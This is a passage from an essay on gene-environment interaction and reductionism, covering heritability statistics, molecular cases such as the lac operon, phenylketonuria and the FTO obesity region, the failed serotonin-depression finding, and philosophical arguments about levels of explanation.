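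The variance of each part is the average of its squared values. If the two soils are equally common, the variance is 100 for soil, 25 for interaction and 0 for genotype. Genotype still affects yield in both soils. B yields twice as much as A in poor soil and A yields a third more than B in rich soil, but these differences cancel when averaged across the two soils.

The result changes if one alters the mix of soils and leaves the plants alone:

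| Poor soil | Average yield of A | Average yield of B | Genotype variance | Soil variance | Interaction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 90% | 13 | 21 | 16 | 36 | 9 | 61 |
| 10% | 37 | 29 | 16 | 36 | 9 | 61 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Broad-sense heritability is the share of the total variance attributed to genotype. It is zero in the first row, 16/61 in the second and third, and 100 per cent in the last, although the two norms of reaction are the same in every row. Even in the last row, enriching the soil would quadruple the yield of A. The second and third rows have identical variances, but B is the better crop in one and A in the other.

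The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point in 1974 in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006), during a dispute over IQ in which the psychologist Arthur Jensen had used high heritability to argue that schooling could do little about differences in scores. An analysis of variance is local, because its result depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains. Lewontin also argued against the idea that genetic variance is what would remain if everyone had the same environment, since removing one source of variation can increase the total. If a farmer with equal amounts of both soils sowed only genotype A, there would be no genetic differences, but the variance would rise from 125 to 225.

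Lewontin went too far when he then called the simple analysis of variance useless. A farmer whose land is 90 per cent poor, and will stay that way, learns from it that genotype matters there, and the averages show that B is the better choice. But the farmer can't use it to predict how either genotype would do on different land. The exception is a trait for which genetic and environmental effects simply add up, because the norms of reaction are then parallel and the difference between two genotypes is the same everywhere.

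### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some interactions appear on one scale of measurement but not on another. Suppose genotype C yields 10 kilograms in poor soil and 20 in rich soil, while genotype D yields 20 and 40. Rich soil adds 10 kilograms to C's yield and 20 to D's, so the effects of genotype and soil are not additive on that scale. But rich soil doubles both yields, and doubling a yield always adds the same amount to its logarithm, so the same yields show no interaction on a logarithmic scale.

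The better scale depends on the question. *A Narrative Review of Gene‐Environment Interactions in Pediatric Pulmonology* describes two hypothetical groups of asthma patients whose yearly risk of a flare-up is 5 and 20 per cent. Heavy pollution doubles both risks, so there is no interaction in relative terms, but there is a large one in absolute terms because 5 more patients in every hundred have a flare-up in one group and 20 more in the other. A clinic deciding whom to warn first should use the absolute numbers.

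The choice of scale can affect whether interactions appear in human data. Many recent studies use UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information on about half a million people in Britain. Researchers in this field call almost anything outside the DNA variant an "environment", including age and sex. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* found that interactions between genes and sex in height disappear when height is put on a logarithmic scale. The interactions in testosterone remain, and the logarithmic scale also reveals effects specific to women. Across 32 traits, a change of scale could explain 46 per cent of the interactions between sex and people's overall genetic scores.

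Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of G × E*, offer a way to spot the problem. They prove that if effects add up on some hidden scale, and the recorded scale stretches the upper end of the hidden one, each apparent interaction has the same sign as that gene's main effect. Genuine interactions need not follow this pattern, so consistently matching signs are a warning that the interactions may come from the scale. The pattern can also arise when people at high genetic risk are more likely to receive treatment. Sadowski and colleagues found it to be widespread in UK Biobank for some pairs of traits and environments.

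No such correction could remove the interaction between A and B. Any rescaling that keeps yields in the same order leaves B ahead in poor soil and A ahead in rich soil, but the effects add up only if the difference between A and B is the same in both. Crossing norms are therefore the most secure kind of statistical interaction. Tabery warns that even where a rescaling would remove an interaction, choosing it only for convenience leaves the biological meaning of the result unclear.

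### Why interactions are common but hard to detect in people

Experimenters find interactions readily in plants and animals. Lewontin reproduces data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, in which the curves for many genotypes cross. Interactions have been hard to find in people, as the journal eLife notes in its assessment of *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics*, by Weine, Smith and colleagues. One reason is that researchers cannot grow copies of one person in different environments, as they can with plant cuttings, so they have to compare different people, who differ in thousands of other ways.

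Interactions are also hard to detect because finding them takes very large samples. In *Gene-environment interactions*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev supposes that 1,000 genetic variants influence a trait, that their separate effects account for 20 per cent of its variance, and that their interactions with some environment account for 2 per cent, which is high compared with what researchers have found. On average, each variant then explains 0.02 per cent of the variance by itself and 0.002 per cent through the interaction. An effect that explains a tenth as much variance takes about ten times as many people to detect. For an even chance of detecting a typical variant, researchers would need about 500,000 people for its main effect and about 5 million for its interaction. Testing many environments raises the number further.

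An analysis of variance can also attribute the effects of an interaction to genotype alone. If only one plot in a hundred had rich soil, interaction would make up 3 per cent of the variance in the crop and genotype 83 per cent, though the norms of reaction would cross exactly as before. *Analyzing complex traits and diseases using GxE PRS* suggests that the modest share of variance attributed to interaction in people could be larger if studies covered more varied or extreme conditions. Something similar happens when genes interact with one another. In *Beneath the surface of the sum*, Gusev simulates traits in which variants have an effect only in combination with others, and a model that only adds up separate effects still captures most of the genetic variance.

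Twin studies can also miss gene–environment interaction. They estimate genetic influence by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. When genes interact with the twins' shared home, identical twins share all of that interaction and fraternal twins share about half, which is the same pattern that purely genetic effects produce. Gusev shows that the standard twin model counts all of this interaction as genetic.

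### What the large studies found

Because single interactions are hard to detect, researchers now estimate their combined effect across the genome. Roughly, they test whether genetically similar people resemble each other more in a trait when they also live in similar conditions. They usually compare the result with additive heritability, the share of variance explained by the sum of genetic variants' separate effects.

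Pazokitoroudi, Dahl and colleagues (2023), in *A scalable and robust variance components method reveals insights into the architecture*, studied fifty traits and four "environments" (smoking, sex, age and statin use) in about 300,000 people. They found significant interactions in 69 of the 200 trait–environment pairs, averaging 6.8 per cent of additive heritability. For body mass index and smoking, the figure was 6.3 per cent. For testosterone and sex, the interaction was nearly as large as the additive heritability.

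The count had been 135 before they allowed for uneven noise. Non-genetic factors may make a trait vary more among people who take statins, for example. This extra spread can look like a stronger effect of genes, and a model with no separate term for it will count some of it as interaction. Allowing for it cut the significant results for statins from 40 to 7. Gal, Sankararaman and Rosset (2026) later proved in *Bias in Method-of-Moments Heritability Estimation Under Model Misspecification* that, for a widely used family of methods, leaving out such noise always raises the estimate, even when there is no interaction.

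Liu, Ramteke and Anand (2026), in *A biobank-scale method for learning modulators of gene-environment interaction*, allow for uneven noise and combine several aspects of lifestyle into one score, weighted to maximise interaction. In 291,273 people, interactions with this score explained about 2.3 per cent of the variance in body mass index, and measures related to smoking had the largest weights. Across five traits, the variance explained by interactions ranged from 2.5 per cent of the additive part for height to about 10 per cent for LDL cholesterol.

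Ning and Zhou (2025), in *fastGxE*, report far higher numbers. They estimated that interactions between genes and 42 factors, including age, diet and time spent watching television, explain an average of 15 per cent of the variance across 32 physical traits, compared with 30 per cent for additive effects. Part of the difference is presumably because genes can interact with many factors in many ways, which a single score cannot capture. It is unclear how much comes from the treatment of noise. Despite the large total, Ning and Zhou could locate only nine regions of the genome that interact with these factors. Near the gene FBXO32, a variant has opposite effects on pulse pressure in people aged 38 to 48 and in people aged 64 to 73. The norms of reaction therefore cross, so no change of scale would remove this interaction.

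Many of the interactions also follow fairly simple patterns. *Distinct explanations underlie gene-environment interactions in the UK Biobank* (2025) tested 33 traits against ten environmental variables. In 19 trait–environment pairs, different genetic effects appeared in different environments. In 28 pairs, the environment changed the strength of genetic effects across the whole genome, and in another 15 it seemed to strengthen both genetic and non-genetic effects. Gusev illustrates the second pattern with eyesight and school results. Every variant for poor eyesight lowers results in schools that ignore children who cannot see the board, but has little effect in schools that hand out glasses. Whether schools hand out glasses is then a simple explanation for thousands of interactions.

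### What an interaction term leaves unexplained

Interaction does rule out explaining a trait by dividing it up among its causes. Lewontin illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. For the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a woman's height come from her genes and how many from her diet.

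But we understand the second wall as well as the first, because we know what each man did and how the mortar holds the bricks together. A botanist would likewise look for a mechanism to explain why genotype A gains more from rich soil than B does, such as a difference in how their roots take up nitrogen. The 25 units of interaction variance don't identify that mechanism, but they aren't evidence that there isn't one.

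We already know how the artificial neuron described earlier works. It multiplies its two inputs by 2 and −1, adds the results, and turns negative totals into zero. Suppose the first input is 0 or 1 and the second is 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally common. The neuron's activation is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An analysis of variance assigns a third of the variance in activation to each input and a third to their interaction. If the second input is always 5, the activation is always 0, so the first input seems to have no effect, although its weight is still 2.

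Anyone who knows how the neuron works and how often each input occurs can calculate the whole analysis of variance, but no one can work out the weights from the analysis alone. Moore makes the same objection to Tabery's view that the two research traditions inform each other. Knowledge of a mechanism can explain variation in a population and suggest ways to change it, while a partition of the variance can at most suggest where to look for a mechanism. *Difference Mechanisms* (Tabery, 2008) treats the two questions as more closely connected, because the parts of a mechanism that differ between individuals also cause the differences between those individuals. Neither view supports the argument from emergence. An unexplained interaction term shows that effects are not additive on the chosen scale in the population studied. Whether a lower-level account exists is a separate question, which biologists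 can answer only by looking for the mechanism.

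## How far gene–environment interactions have been traced to molecules

Biologists have looked for the mechanisms behind particular gene–environment interactions since the middle of the last century. They can explain a few of them down to the individual binding steps. For others they have partial and competing accounts, and one famous interaction probably never existed. The explained interactions are the easy cases, but even these contradict the argument from emergence, which assumes that interaction alone prevents explanation at a lower level.

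### A switch in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it needs special proteins to do so. One of them lets lactose into the cell, and an enzyme then splits it into two simpler sugars. The genes for both sit side by side in a stretch of DNA called the lac operon. Around 1960, François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out how the bacterium turns these genes on only when there is lactose to digest. With details that others added later, the steps are these:

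1. To make the proteins, a molecule called RNA polymerase has to attach to the DNA at the start of the operon and copy the genes into RNA.
2. A separate gene codes for a repressor, a protein that binds to a short sequence near the starting point, the operator, and gets in the polymerase's way.
3. The repressor sometimes falls off, so every cell has a few copies of the proteins. When lactose appears, a little gets in, and the enzyme turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
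4. Allolactose fits into a pocket in the repressor and changes its shape, so that it no longer grips the operator firmly. The polymerase can now copy the genes, and the cell makes roughly a thousand times as much enzyme.

Mutations in the repressor's gene interact strongly with the environment. The table gives rough amounts of enzyme, with a normal cell without lactose set at 1. All values are for cells without glucose, a preferred sugar that keeps the operon's output low.

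| Repressor | No lactose | Lactose |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1,000 |
| Disabled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unable to bind allolactose | 1 | 1 |

Disabling the repressor has a very large effect when lactose is absent and hardly any when it is present. No change of scale could remove this interaction, because the mutation has an effect in only one of the two environments. A mutation that stops the repressor from binding allolactose shows the reverse pattern, with a large effect only when lactose is present. The same four steps explain both patterns.

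The steps also lead to correct predictions about new cases. Jacob and Monod gave mutant bacteria a second copy of the region on a separate piece of DNA. This restored normal control if the fault was in the repressor's gene, because a working repressor can drift to any operator in the cell. It did not restore control if the fault was in the operator, because an operator affects only the DNA it is part of. Biologists have explained this gene–environment interaction wholly in terms of molecules.

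### An inherited disease that a diet prevents

Phenylketonuria affects about one baby in 10,000 in Europe. The gene involved codes for a liver enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid found in nearly all dietary protein, into tyrosine. A child with two faulty copies converts too little. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine in the child's blood rises to many times the normal level, and most such children develop severe intellectual disabilities. If they eat very little phenylalanine from the first weeks of life, their intelligence usually develops within the normal range. Other children can eat ordinary food without harm.

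Biologists know in detail how the gene affects the enzyme and how the enzyme affects phenylalanine levels in the blood, but they are less sure how excess phenylalanine damages the brain. It competes with other amino acids for entry into the brain and disturbs the insulation around nerve fibres. Researchers still disagree about how much each process contributes to the damage, but doctors found the remedy without settling this.

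The chemistry also explains how a mother's genotype can become part of her child's environment. If a woman with phenylketonuria stops her diet and becomes pregnant, her phenylalanine crosses the placenta and can damage the child's brain, even if the child's own enzyme works.

### A region linked to obesity

The common genetic variants with the strongest known link to body weight lie inside the gene *FTO*. Adults with two copies of the risk version weigh about three kilograms more on average than adults with none. The region contains 89 common variants that Europeans usually inherit together, so researchers can't tell from population statistics alone which of them affects weight. None alters a protein, so they presumably work by changing how active some gene is.

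Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, proposed a complete causal chain from a single DNA letter to stored fat. They studied immature fat cells from 52 healthy people with two copies of the risk version and 48 with none. At rs1421085, the position they singled out, the usual letter is T and the risk letter is C. The repressor ARID5B can bind to the DNA when the letter is T, but not when it is C. The surrounding DNA is an enhancer, a sequence that raises the activity of genes. Without its repressor, this enhancer doubles the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which lie up to 1.2 million letters away. Developing fat cells then tend to become white fat, which stores energy, instead of beige fat, which burns it as heat, and heat production falls by a factor of five.

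The risk letter, C, works much like a damaged operator in the lac operon. The best evidence comes from gene editing by Claussnitzer and colleagues. When they changed the C to a T in a patient's cells, expression of *IRX3* and *IRX5* fell to its usual level and heat production rose sevenfold. The two genes responded to the repair only if ARID5B was present, as they should if the C works this way. The C also interacted with the environment, since cold made fat cells produce more of a heat-generating protein only if they lacked the C.

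Later work confirmed parts of this chain. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* also found lower heat production in human cells with the risk letter. In *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry*, Laber, Forcisi and colleagues (2021) deleted 82 letters at the matching place in mice. In immature fat cells from under the skin, *Irx3* and *Irx5* became about a third less active. The mice gained slightly less weight than normal mice, but only if they were male and ate a high-fat diet. The interaction with diet is therefore real in these mice, but small. In fat from around the organs, *Irx3* became more active, and Laber and colleagues could not say whether the deletion caused this directly.

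Other results suggest that the single-letter account is incomplete. Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues (2021), in *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5*, tested 87 variants from the region and confirmed that four of them, each in a separate enhancer, change gene activity in immature fat cells. Two of these also change it in nerve cells. Mice without *Irx3* had a weaker preference for sugar water, and among 118,950 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the risk letter was associated with a preference for sweet food over salty. Deleting the whole region in mice lowered *Irx3* and *Irx5* activity in the brain before birth but not in adulthood.

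Claussnitzer also co-authored that study. Another co-author, Marcelo Nóbrega, who had favoured the brain over fat tissue, concluded that "everyone was right", according to UChicago Medicine's *Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes*.

The results of later mouse experiments are less consistent. In 2023, researchers reported that giving mice the risk letter made their brown fat produce more heat, and that the effect ran through *Fto* itself. Sullivan, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Mice Harboring the Obesity-Associated SNP rs1420185 Exhibit Increased Body Weight* (the title misprints the variant's number), found that such mice ate more, burned less energy and gained more weight, and that raising *Irx3* activity in one part of the brain was enough to increase weight and food intake. Room temperature may explain some of the conflict. The 2025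 mice lived in warm cages, where a mouse needs no extra heat, and the effects on fatness in the 2023 experiment were weaker in such warmth. *FTO promotes weight gain via altering Kif1a splicing and axonal vesicle trafficking* reports that mice weigh less if certain appetite neurons lack *Fto*, which is evidence that the gene affects weight but not that the human variants act through it.

The FTO region is a partly solved case. Researchers disagree about which variants, genes and tissues matter most, and nobody yet knows how much of the three kilograms comes from fat cells and how much from appetite. But all the competing accounts are molecular, researchers are testing them by editing DNA, and nothing in the dispute suggests that a molecular account is impossible.

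### Serotonin, stress and depression

In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported the most famous gene–environment interaction in psychiatry. They studied 847 people aged 26, from a group born in Dunedin, New Zealand, that they had followed since childhood. The gene they examined codes for a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and common antidepressants block that protein. A stretch of DNA that regulates the gene comes in a short and a long version. Among people who had been through at least four stressful events since they were 21, 33 per cent of those with at least one short version had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17 per cent of those with two long ones.

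Earlier research suggested a mechanism for the finding. Laboratory work had linked the short version of the gene to lower activity, and mice and monkeys with comparable genetic differences reacted more strongly to stress. Caspi and colleagues also checked that events after age 21 did not "predict" depression before that age, as they might have if a tendency to get into trouble had caused both.

The weak point was the small number of people. Only 29 members of the group had two long versions and at least four stressful events, so the 17 per cent who became depressed were about five people. If five more had become depressed, the difference would have disappeared.

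Two large projects tested the claim while avoiding the usual weaknesses of small studies. For *Collaborative meta-Analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues published their plan before starting the analysis and invited every qualifying group that had worked on the question, as well as groups with unpublished data. Each group ran the same program on its own data. Across 31 data sets and 38,802 people, stress clearly raised the risk of depression, the gene had no effect, and the two did not interact significantly under any definition of stress or depression. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, gives one of this project's main results as an odds ratio of 1.05 (margin of error 0.91 to 1.21), where 1 would mean that stress raises the odds of depression equally whichever version of the gene people have.

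University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) describes the other project, in which Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues examined the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most. Their samples ranged from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. Childhood trauma raised the odds of having ever been depressed by about 65 per cent, but the odds ratio for its interaction with the serotonin gene was 0.99, where 1 would mean no interaction. Large surveys may measure depression and trauma too crudely to detect an interaction, so Border and Keller simulated the effect of such errors. They found that even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, their study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find.

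Some reviews still find an interaction. Tabery (2013), in *Gene-Environment Interaction in the 21st Century*, noted that a 2009 meta-analysis found no interaction while a 2011 one found one, and interpreted the dispute as one between statistical and causal understandings of interaction. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* pooled 22 studies and reported an odds ratio of 1.14. The effect came entirely from studies of chronic stress, where the odds ratio was 1.43, compared with 1.01 in studies of acute stress.

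These reviews deserve less weight than the two large tests because they depend on what researchers chose to publish. Among studies of this kind in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009, 96 per cent of first reports were positive, but only 27 per cent of attempts to replicate them were. A small effect limited to long-lasting stress remains possible, but the large effect reported in 2003 was very probably a false positive.

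Emergence in any sense requires a real pattern at the higher level. In this case the pattern disappeared once studies included enough people, so there was nothing to trace to molecules, and the case is not evidence for emergence. Genes still matter for depression, which is moderately heritable. Keller told the University of Colorado Boulder that very many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect.

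### Thousands of small effects

Depression is typical in this respect. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that, when researchers divided the genome into pieces of a million letters, between 71 and 100 per cent of the pieces contributed to the heritability of schizophrenia. It is hard to believe that nearly every part of the genome does something specific to schizophrenia.

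In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model as an explanation. They divide genes into core genes, which act directly on a trait, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by altering the activity of core genes. Genes in a cell regulate one another through a dense network, so almost any gene that is active in the relevant cells will slightly affect some core gene. Because peripheral genes vastly outnumber core genes, they account for most of the heritability.

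Suppose ten core genes each account for 1 per cent of a trait's genetic variance, and 5,000 peripheral genes share the remaining 90 per cent equally. Each peripheral gene accounts for less than a fiftieth as much variance as a core gene, but together the peripheral genes account for nine times as much as the core genes.

Subirana-Granés and colleagues favour the model and cite some evidence for it. Most of the heritable variation in gene activity seems to come from many weak influences in distant parts of the genome, which is what a dense network would produce. In schizophrenia, a set of genes connected with *TCF4* is associated with the disorder even when researchers leave out variants in *TCF4* itself.

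Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that nobody had shown that common diseases have a small number of core genes. They thought the model might underestimate how complicated such diseases are, and advised researchers not to design their studies around a search for core genes. They also wanted more work on dividing patients into groups, since different biological processes may lead to the same diagnosis. It is also unclear what it means for a core gene to act "directly" on a trait, since every gene acts through something else. A supporter of the model who fails to find core genes can therefore always say that they lie further along the causal chain.

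Both sides accept that the influences pass through molecules. If the model is right, the explanation of a trait like schizophrenia has a short part about what the core genes do and a very long part about how everything else affects them. If Wray and colleagues are right, there may be no short part. In either case, a complete account might exist but be too long for anyone to read.

### Genes that act through other people

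The psychologist Eric Turkheimer has argued more radically, since the 1990s, that a trait can be heritable without having any genetic mechanism worth looking for. Divorce is moderately heritable in twin studies, but few people expect biologists to discover its molecular basis.

Turkheimer (2019), in *Causation and Mechanism*, gives the example of a society that abuses red-haired children, who then score badly on IQ tests. Genes for red hair cause low IQ in that society by every usual test, since red-haired children score lower than their siblings without red hair, and editing the genes would raise their scores. But nobody who asks about the genetics of intelligence is looking for this kind of cause.

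A slight correlation between a genetic variant and IQ could have several sources. The variant might help build a more efficient brain, or it might work as red hair does. It might merely be more common in some cultural group. Or it might be an early link in a long chain of causes, like a letter of recommendation that leads to a Nobel Prize thirty years later. Turkheimer suspects that all of these contribute to polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants. He therefore objects to claims that such a score explains why one person did better at school than another.

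In the red-hair society, a child's molecules explain the red hair but not the abuse. This is the best support in genetics for the idea that lower-level explanations eventually fail. But the explanation fails here simply because a description of the child's molecules leaves out the people whose prejudices connect the gene to the test score. Someone who knew about those people could trace every step from gene to score. Turkheimer himself ends by urging researchers to look for mechanisms, so he does not think the search is always hopeless.

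Gene–environment interactions can sometimes be traced to molecules even for behaviour. Many people in East Asia have a version of the gene *ALDH2* that codes for a weak enzyme. When they drink alcohol, a toxic by-product builds up, and they flush and feel ill, so most of them drink little. How well this protects them from alcoholism depends on the society around them. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that the share of Japanese alcoholics with one copy of the weak version rose from 2.5 per cent in 1979 to 13 per cent in 1992. The enzyme presumably didn't change in those years, but drinking customs did. Explaining the rise requires both the chemistry and the customs, and how the two interact is well understood.

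### Prediction without an account

Even inside the cell, gene regulation is much more complicated in humans than in bacteria. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (June 2026) describes some of the reasons. A bacterial repressor fits its binding site closely, whereas human regulatory proteins bind less selectively and usually work in groups. The same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and silence it in another. Humans have hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, and biologists don't know where they all are or which genes they control. DNA folds into loops that bring distant enhancers near their genes, and the loops change from moment to moment and differ even between two cells of the same type.

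Some researchers now use machine-learning models, such as Evo 2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, to deal with this complexity. Both are trained on huge quantities of DNA sequence, and AlphaGenome also uses laboratory measurements of what cells do with it. Given a sequence and a version with one letter changed, AlphaGenome can predict how the change will affect the activity of nearby genes. Sobreira and colleagues used two older models of this kind to check their four FTO variants, and the predictions agreed with the laboratory results.

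In terms of the four meanings of "explain", these models offer prediction and very little understanding. Quanta Magazine reasonably treats this as a serious shortcoming, since a black box will not satisfy anyone who wants to know how the genome works. But the predictions still count against one version of the argument from emergence. If a model can predict from the sequence which letter will change a gene's activity, then the sequence contains much of the answer, whether or not anyone can describe how to extract it.

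The models also have limits that better training on DNA alone would not remove. AlphaGenome can process up to a million letters at a time, so the obesity variant and *IRX5* do not fit in the same window. The geneticist Wendy Bickmore expects the model to be useful but says data are missing on the body's many cell types and how they change during development. Diet, microbes and culture are not in the DNA sequence. A model given only DNA could not have shown that phenylketonuria is harmless on the right diet, just as Jacob and Monod could not have understood the lac operon without adding lactose. Bickmore nevertheless thinks the workings of the genome are understandable and that researchers are settling on a common framework.

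### What makes an interaction hard to trace

These cases differ in how many causes are at work, how large their effects are, and how long the path is from the DNA to the trait. Interaction can't explain the difference, because all the cases involve it, including the easiest.

The size of an effect matters mostly because it determines whether researchers can find the cause and experiment on it. Disabling the lac repressor changes enzyme output a thousandfold, so researchers can detect the effect in a few dishes of bacteria. Variants in the FTO region shift body weight by a few kilograms, and geneticists needed data from thousands of people to find the region and then years of gene editing to learn something about how it works. Most variants linked to depression have such weak effects that nobody has reason to spend years studying any one of them.

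When a trait has many causes, the full explanation is long, but this doesn't by itself make any one cause hard to understand. The length of the causal path from gene to trait is a separate problem. Height has thousands of small genetic causes, but most of them presumably act inside the body, on bones and hormones. *ALDH2* is a single gene with a large effect, but explaining its influence on alcoholism requires describing social factors such as parties and employers. When a causal path runs through society, even a complete molecular description of the person leaves out some of the causes.

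The second premise of the argument from emergence, that nobody can explain interactive behaviour at the lowest level, is therefore false as a general claim. It is currently true of depression and school results, but the known reasons are that each cause has a small effect, there are many causes, and facts about the surroundings are missing. These are serious difficulties, and the first two may never go away. But they are not evidence that the molecules and their surroundings together fail to determine the outcome.

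## Whether a higher-level explanation can be better than a complete lower-level one

Many philosophers think that even a complete lower-level account of a plant's height or a neural network's refusal would be a poor explanation. They prefer a shorter one in higher-level terms, and some hold that the shorter one would be better even for a reader with unlimited time and memory.

### Pegs, money and chromosomes

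The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known example in 1975. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch along each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but each face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, these measurements explain the result.

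Somebody could instead list the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board, roughly 10²⁴ of them, and derive the same result from the laws of physics. Putnam thought this derivation was objectively worse than the explanation by shape, for reasons Sober (1999) sets out in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. Putnam held that more general explanations are better, and the explanation by shape covers pegs of any rigid material. He also agreed with Alan Garfinkel that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". Moving a few atoms changes the assumptions of the atomic derivation but not the explanation by shape.

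Putnam did not mind whether people called the atomic account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. The distinction matters for the argument from emergence, because even a terrible explanation at the lowest level would contradict the argument's second premise.

The peg is an example of multiple realisability, in which many different lower-level states can make up the same higher-level state. Many arrangements of atoms would form a rigid cube of that size, so although the arrangement determines the shape, it cannot be inferred from the shape alone. Sober notes that the philosophers who use this argument accept that the lower level determines the higher one, and deny only that it explains what the higher one explains.

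Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned the idea against the reduction of whole sciences. His example is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. Reducing such a law to physics, in the sense Fodor attacks, takes a physical law and two "bridge laws" that match each economic term with a physical one:

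- the economic law: *S*₁ → *S*₂
- the bridge laws: *S*₁ ⇄ *P*₁ and *S*₂ ⇄ *P*₂
- the physical law: *P*₁ → *P*₂

The bridge laws are the difficulty, because people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description of all these would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every kind of money that people could have invented but didn't. Fodor thought it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if everything on that list also formed a single kind in physics.

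Fodor was not a strong emergentist. He was willing to accept that every payment is a physical event that obeys physical laws, and he said that whether economics can be reduced to physics is an empirical question. His argument is about laws that cover many different cases. It gives no reason to doubt that physics could explain a single payment, or that weights and activations could explain a single refusal.

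Sober doubts that the list is a problem even for laws. Suppose we can derive from physics that every physical form of the cause leads to some physical form of the effect. Then the cause always leads to the effect, and Sober sees no mystery left over just because the derivation contains the word "or". The law that water boils above 100 °C also covers an endless list of cases. The comparison is imperfect because water boils in the same way at all those temperatures, whereas beads and cheques change hands by quite different physical processes. Still, the derivation shows why the higher-level law holds. But physics gives no reason to draw up that particular list, because only someone who already has the concept of money would put beads and cheques together.

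Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, gives an example closer to working science, a rule of genetics that Gregor Mendel discovered and later geneticists corrected. Suppose a plant has versions A and a of one gene and B and b of another, and the two genes lie on different chromosomes, the long structures that carry a cell's DNA. Each of the plant's sex cells receives one version of each gene, and the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab are equally common. Geneticists call this independent assortment.

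The explanation is meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces sex cells. Chromosomes line up in matching pairs, and each pair then separates, so every sex cell receives one chromosome from each pair. Each pair separates independently of the others, so each combination of chromosomes from two pairs has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The arithmetic would be the same if somebody took two pairs of gloves and, without looking, put one glove from each pair into each of two boxes.

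Kitcher argues that adding the chemistry would make this explanation worse, by burying it in "a welter of irrelevant detail". It matters only that something holds the pairs together and something then pulls them apart. Chemical bonds could do this, and so, in principle, could gravity. A molecular derivation would therefore describe the rearrangement of molecules without showing that meiosis is a pair-separation process, or that any such process gives the same proportions. Kitcher concludes that the derivation would leave something out, and that people prefer the simpler explanation not only because of their cognitive limits.

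Kitcher thinks the molecules are useful for answering later questions. The answer to why the chromosome pairs separate independently involves the spindle, a system of threads along which the chromosomes move apart, and further questions about the spindle lead to chemistry. Each answer suits its own question, and he objects to adding the later answers to the first one.

### What molecular biology contributes

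In *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won’t Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, Waters observed that by 1990 philosophers treated genetics as a "paradigm of nonreduction" and drew lessons from it for psychology and social science. Waters thought the example did not support those lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* gives the main objection to Kitcher's case: the molecular machinery that pairs and separates chromosomes is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans, and nothing biologists have learned about it suggests that gravity plays a role. So one molecular account can cover the organisms geneticists study and still show the pattern.

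This objection also applies outside genetics. *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* points out that generality favours higher-level explanations only if they are in fact more general, so it connects the argument with Fodor's appeal to multiple realisability. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have since tried to show that many of the standard examples of multiple realisability are not examples of it.

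Dominance would have been a better example for Kitcher than meiosis. A version of a gene is dominant if one copy is enough to produce its effect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that dominance arises through very different mechanisms in different cases. In phenylketonuria, the working version is dominant because a single copy makes enough of the enzyme. In Huntington's disease, the harmful version is dominant because the protein it codes for damages nerve cells even when the other copy is normal. Someone who wants to know what proportion of children will inherit either disease can ignore this difference and just note which version is dominant.

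Waters draws the opposite conclusion from dominance. If a more unified explanation were always better, the shallow explanation in terms of dominance would be better than the deeper molecular one, and that is hard to accept. A doctor would certainly want the molecular explanation, since supplying the missing enzyme would help a child with phenylketonuria, but supplying more of the normal protein would not remove the harmful protein in Huntington's disease.

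The higher level is also not always as simple as it looks. Alfred Sturtevant, a founder of classical genetics, wrote that red eye colour in fruit flies requires at least five genes and probably very many more, although a difference in a single gene separates red-eyed flies from white-eyed ones. Classical geneticists used such differences to explain patterns of inheritance, and molecular biologists now routinely find the same differences in the DNA.

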